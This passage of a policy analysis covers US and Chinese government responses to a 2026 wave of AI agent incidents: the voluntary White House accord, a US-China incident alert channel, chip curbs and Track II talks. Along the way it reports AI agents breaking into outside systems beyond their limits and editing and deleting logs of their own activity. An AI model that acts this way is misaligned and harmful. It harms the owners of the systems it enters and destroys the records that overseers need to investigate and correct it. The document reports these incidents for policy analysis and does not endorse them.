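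OpenAI's position was less clear. Altman said in September that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day, according to Basu, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

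### A promise without penalties

The US government's most direct response came on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

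- Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
- A separate internal team to check that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people.

The companies also promised to make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This promise, which nobody would have written a year earlier, is the clearest effect of the summer's incidents on any official document.

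The accord is voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements and no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that the companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated the work as finished. The accord has no provisions on the speed of AI development, which is why Gan found that it would reduce the danger without slowing the race.

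On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). Congress has been slower. In September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. A group of Democrats also asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess to pass safeguards, but he answered that rushing them would lose the race to China.

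### Why neither government will slow down

Trump gave the same answer as Johnson. In the week after the September warnings, he called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and wrote that whoever wins AI wins. He feared that regulation would give ground to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American.

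After Xi's visit later that month, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two, and said that a country in the lead does not open itself up to the other, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the race models, a team that far ahead has room to be careful, but Trump drew the opposite conclusion. Giving up some of the lead for safety looks wasteful if the goal is to keep the lead rather than use it as time to be careful.

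The Chinese government talks more about the danger, but it has also rejected a slowdown. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, Xi warned that people could lose control of AI, and in July he called for international cooperation to prevent that. In September China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. One US official told the Los Angeles Times that this matched what Chinese leaders think in private. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said Beijing was following the American incidents very closely.

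Yet Chinese leaders see pacing as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance", according to Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. The foreign ministry accused Washington of fearmongering and vicious competition. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei had talked about keeping democracies ahead. It is also convenient, because it lets China blame American companies for the most dangerous work while Chinese firms try to reproduce the results. Remler, who is now at the Center for a New American Security, thinks it is a huge leap to assume that fear of losing control would make Beijing want a negotiated solution, particularly while it thinks it is behind.

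People who work on AI safety in China suggest less ambitious goals than a coordinated slowdown. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that proposing a slowdown might be the wrong way to approach Chinese firms and officials. She would start with shared cybersecurity practices and with keeping AI away from terrorists. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own sake, whatever the other does. This doesn't require the countries to trust each other, but it only deals with risks that a country is willing to reduce alone. A government that thinks caution would make it lose the race may not be cautious, even when caution is in its interest.

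### Chips, data centres and drones

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules cover remote access, to stop Chinese customers getting round the export ban by renting computing power in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. China's strongest would be to use its control of rare earths and other minerals that American factories need.

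Bessent directly cited cyberattacks as a reason to compete with China on AI. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. He was referring to attacks that used Chinese models, not to the break-ins by American agents.

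Other causes of the latest US chip curbs look stronger than the incidents. The United States has restricted chip exports to China for years. Trump's cabinet was divided, with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in favour of selling more chips and Bessent more hawkish. Then in November Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia after admitting an affair with a woman whom US security services suspected of spying for China. China's foreign ministry called the suspicion groundless. Investigators were also looking into alleged smuggling of Nvidia's best chips. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* said Chinese officials attribute the latest curbs to the divisions that this scandal exposed. Under that pressure, the US government would probably have tightened the rules even if there had been no runaway agents.

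Trump also wants more computing capacity in the United States. After the summit he said he would keep pushing for data centres and would penalise American companies that tried to build them abroad. But in November voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures CNBC counted on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). They complained mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution. If American AI development slows in the next few years, a shortage of data centre sites could be a bigger cause than anything an AI agent has done.

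The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work. Nothing connects this plan to the break-ins. Armies have been watching drones in Ukraine for years, and the AI Arsenal was already in the 2027 budget request. But the Pentagon evidently still wants autonomous weapons, even though the break-ins involved agents that ignored their limits.

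### A channel for AI incidents

The most promising new measure is a line of communication between Washington and Beijing. Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Americans left out chip controls, which had derailed the Geneva talks. The two sides also held their first AI dialogue under Trump that month, as part of a round of trade talks.

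Xi's state visit followed within days. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session due by November. They also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same terms but says "AI" instead of "SI". The match is reassuring because the White House had not confirmed the dialogue that China announced after the May summit.

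The US and China agreed on nothing further and did not sign a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after they had nearly gone to war. Encouragingly, Washington and Beijing agreed on this one before any AI incident between them. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, and military officials from both sides met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid miscalculation.

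### What Shenzhen added

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue. He hoped the two sides would share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He added that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

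Trump and Xi met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they both wanted at least "minimum guardrails" on superintelligence but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. Back in Washington he announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

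Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. If both governments confirm this, it would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other military decisions. But Bessent said it in a television interview, and Xi's reported remarks were more general. According to Global Times, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control.

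Even taken at face value, the rule covers only major operations and doesn't define "involved." A blockade is clearly a major operation, but using software to disable a foreign server in response to an intrusion probably isn't, and Brundage's flash war would begin with that kind of response. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence for an hour or that somebody presses a button. The new drone command could follow the rule and still let its drones choose targets once an officer has launched the operation.

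As of 5 December 2026, Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later this month. It is not yet known whether the summit will produce anything firmer. They have a reason to hurry, because their trade truce runs out on 10 January.

### What counts, who answers and who would believe it

No public document defines an AI incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. These would call for different messages. If somebody in China stole an American model, for example, the US government would be accusing its partner of a crime and might prefer not to reveal that it had noticed the theft. A narrow definition, such as "an AI agent has entered systems in the other country without its operator's permission",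 would be easier to follow and cover the most dangerous misunderstanding.

It is also unclear who staffs each end of the channel. No public statement sets out what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent leads the American side, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first dialogue took place within the trade talks. This has advantages, since the trade officials meet often and know each other. But a Treasury official is an odd choice of contact for an incident involving an AI agent in a missile command's network, and a quarrel over tariffs could shut down the channel too. The 2024 dialogue did not survive the change of president, mainly because of how the American side had staffed it, according to Asia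 Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

A government also can't use a direct line to another capital to share news of an incident that a company hasn't told it about. News of both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach was slow to reach the people who needed it. The US government would need a rule requiring companies to report incidents to it within hours, and the accord doesn't contain one.

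Checking a denial is the hardest part. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same Straits Times article, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

A bare denial is weak evidence of innocence. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a breach was deliberate. An innocent government would always deny it, and a guilty one would deny it nine times out of ten. After a denial, the chance that the breach was deliberate falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. If the denial comes with computer records that a guilty government could fake convincingly only one time in five, the chance falls to 17 per cent. In the earlier example of the power cut, frightened officials armed whenever the chance of a foreign attack was above 20 per cent, so they would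 still arm after a bare denial but not after seeing the records.

Those records would be hard to get from a government. OpenAI could open its files to outside investigators because it had little to lose by that point, but an intelligence agency whose AI agents had escaped from a secret test would have to show a rival how those agents worked. Even an honest government might have only partial records, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack edited and deleted logs of their own activity. The two countries could make this easier by agreeing in advance what evidence each would hand over, perhaps to a technical team that reports only whether the evidence supports the government's account. Neither country has said publicly that it is working on such an agreement.

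### Advice from the unofficial talks

American and Chinese experts have discussed such problems for seven years in a private dialogue run by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It is a "Track II" dialogue, meaning the participants are former officials and scholars who don't speak for their governments, so they can try out ideas that either government can disown.

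In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, an American participant, describes the talks as resting on mutual interest. The participants don't assume that the two countries trust each other, but both countries worry that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make biological weapons or to hack. They also worry about drifting into a war that neither intended. His colleague Ryan Hass calls the official talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of what the meeting was for. He says diplomats should agree on the agenda beforehand, and suggests starting with AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure.

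The United States and China should also send delegations with similar expertise. In 2024 the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The article lists other issues the governments have to settle, including models that anyone can download, China's access to American models, and whether the talks should cover chip controls.

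On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argues that China and the United States should cooperate in practical ways while competing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao finds it remarkable that the two countries held no official AI dialogue for more than two years while incidents multiplied. Chinese experts have suggested measures such as exchanges on how to test models, joint or parallel exercises, and an agreed vocabulary for risks.

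The exercises may be the most useful of these ideas. If officials in Washington and Beijing spent a day pretending that an American AI agent was loose in a Chinese hospital network, they would soon discover that they had no agreed definition of an incident, no telephone number to call and no evidence to exchange. An exercise costs little, reveals few secrets and doesn't slow anyone's AI development, so even a government determined to win the race could agree to it.

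Some people at the UN want an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Edelman likes the clarity of the idea but doubts it fits, because private companies invented modern AI and no state has a monopoly on it. He also expects an international body to be slower than national governments, which are already too slow.

### Did the incidents cause any of this?

A policy that follows an incident may have other causes. The table gives a best guess about each of the main ones.

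| Response | When it began | Did the break-ins cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China talks on AI | May, after Mythos | No, but they probably made the incident channel more urgent |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | 28 July | Possibly in part |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Probably in part |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Yes |
| New chip restrictions | 16 November, after years of earlier ones | Probably very little |
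| Anthropic's training delay | 30 November | Amodei says no, though they may have helped indirectly |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Memo of 30 November | No sign of it |

The measures most clearly linked to the break-ins restrain companies, and the measures that look most like racing have other explanations. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that any frightening AI incident speeds up the race. It is much weaker evidence about what would follow an attack by a foreign state, the case where earlier history gives the most reason to expect a build-up.

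Trump's change of tone shows how hard it is to assign causes, since events that had little to do with AI agents may have influenced him more than the agents did. In September he called AI dangers a hoax, and two months later he wanted guardrails with China. In between, voters turned against data centres in the election, and there was a string of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the aviation authority and elsewhere. KJZZ links the outages to his replacement of the White House cyber director. However, officials and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026).

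Restraint and racing also increased together, often within the same company or government. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 three weeks before it announced its training delay, and the United States tightened its chip rules three days before discussing guardrails. These actions can be consistent, since nobody gains from a war that starts by mistake and two rivals can work to prevent one while competing on everything else. But if the channel makes leaders feel that an accident would be manageable, they may put more agents into sensitive places than they otherwise would, just as companies in Gan's model respond to audits by speeding up.

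The talks may depend on the United States staying ahead. Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks with China, and that China is more willing to talk because it seems to be falling behind. If Chinese laboratories caught up, or an attack made Americans believe they had, Trump would lose that confidence and Xi would have less reason to seek talks.
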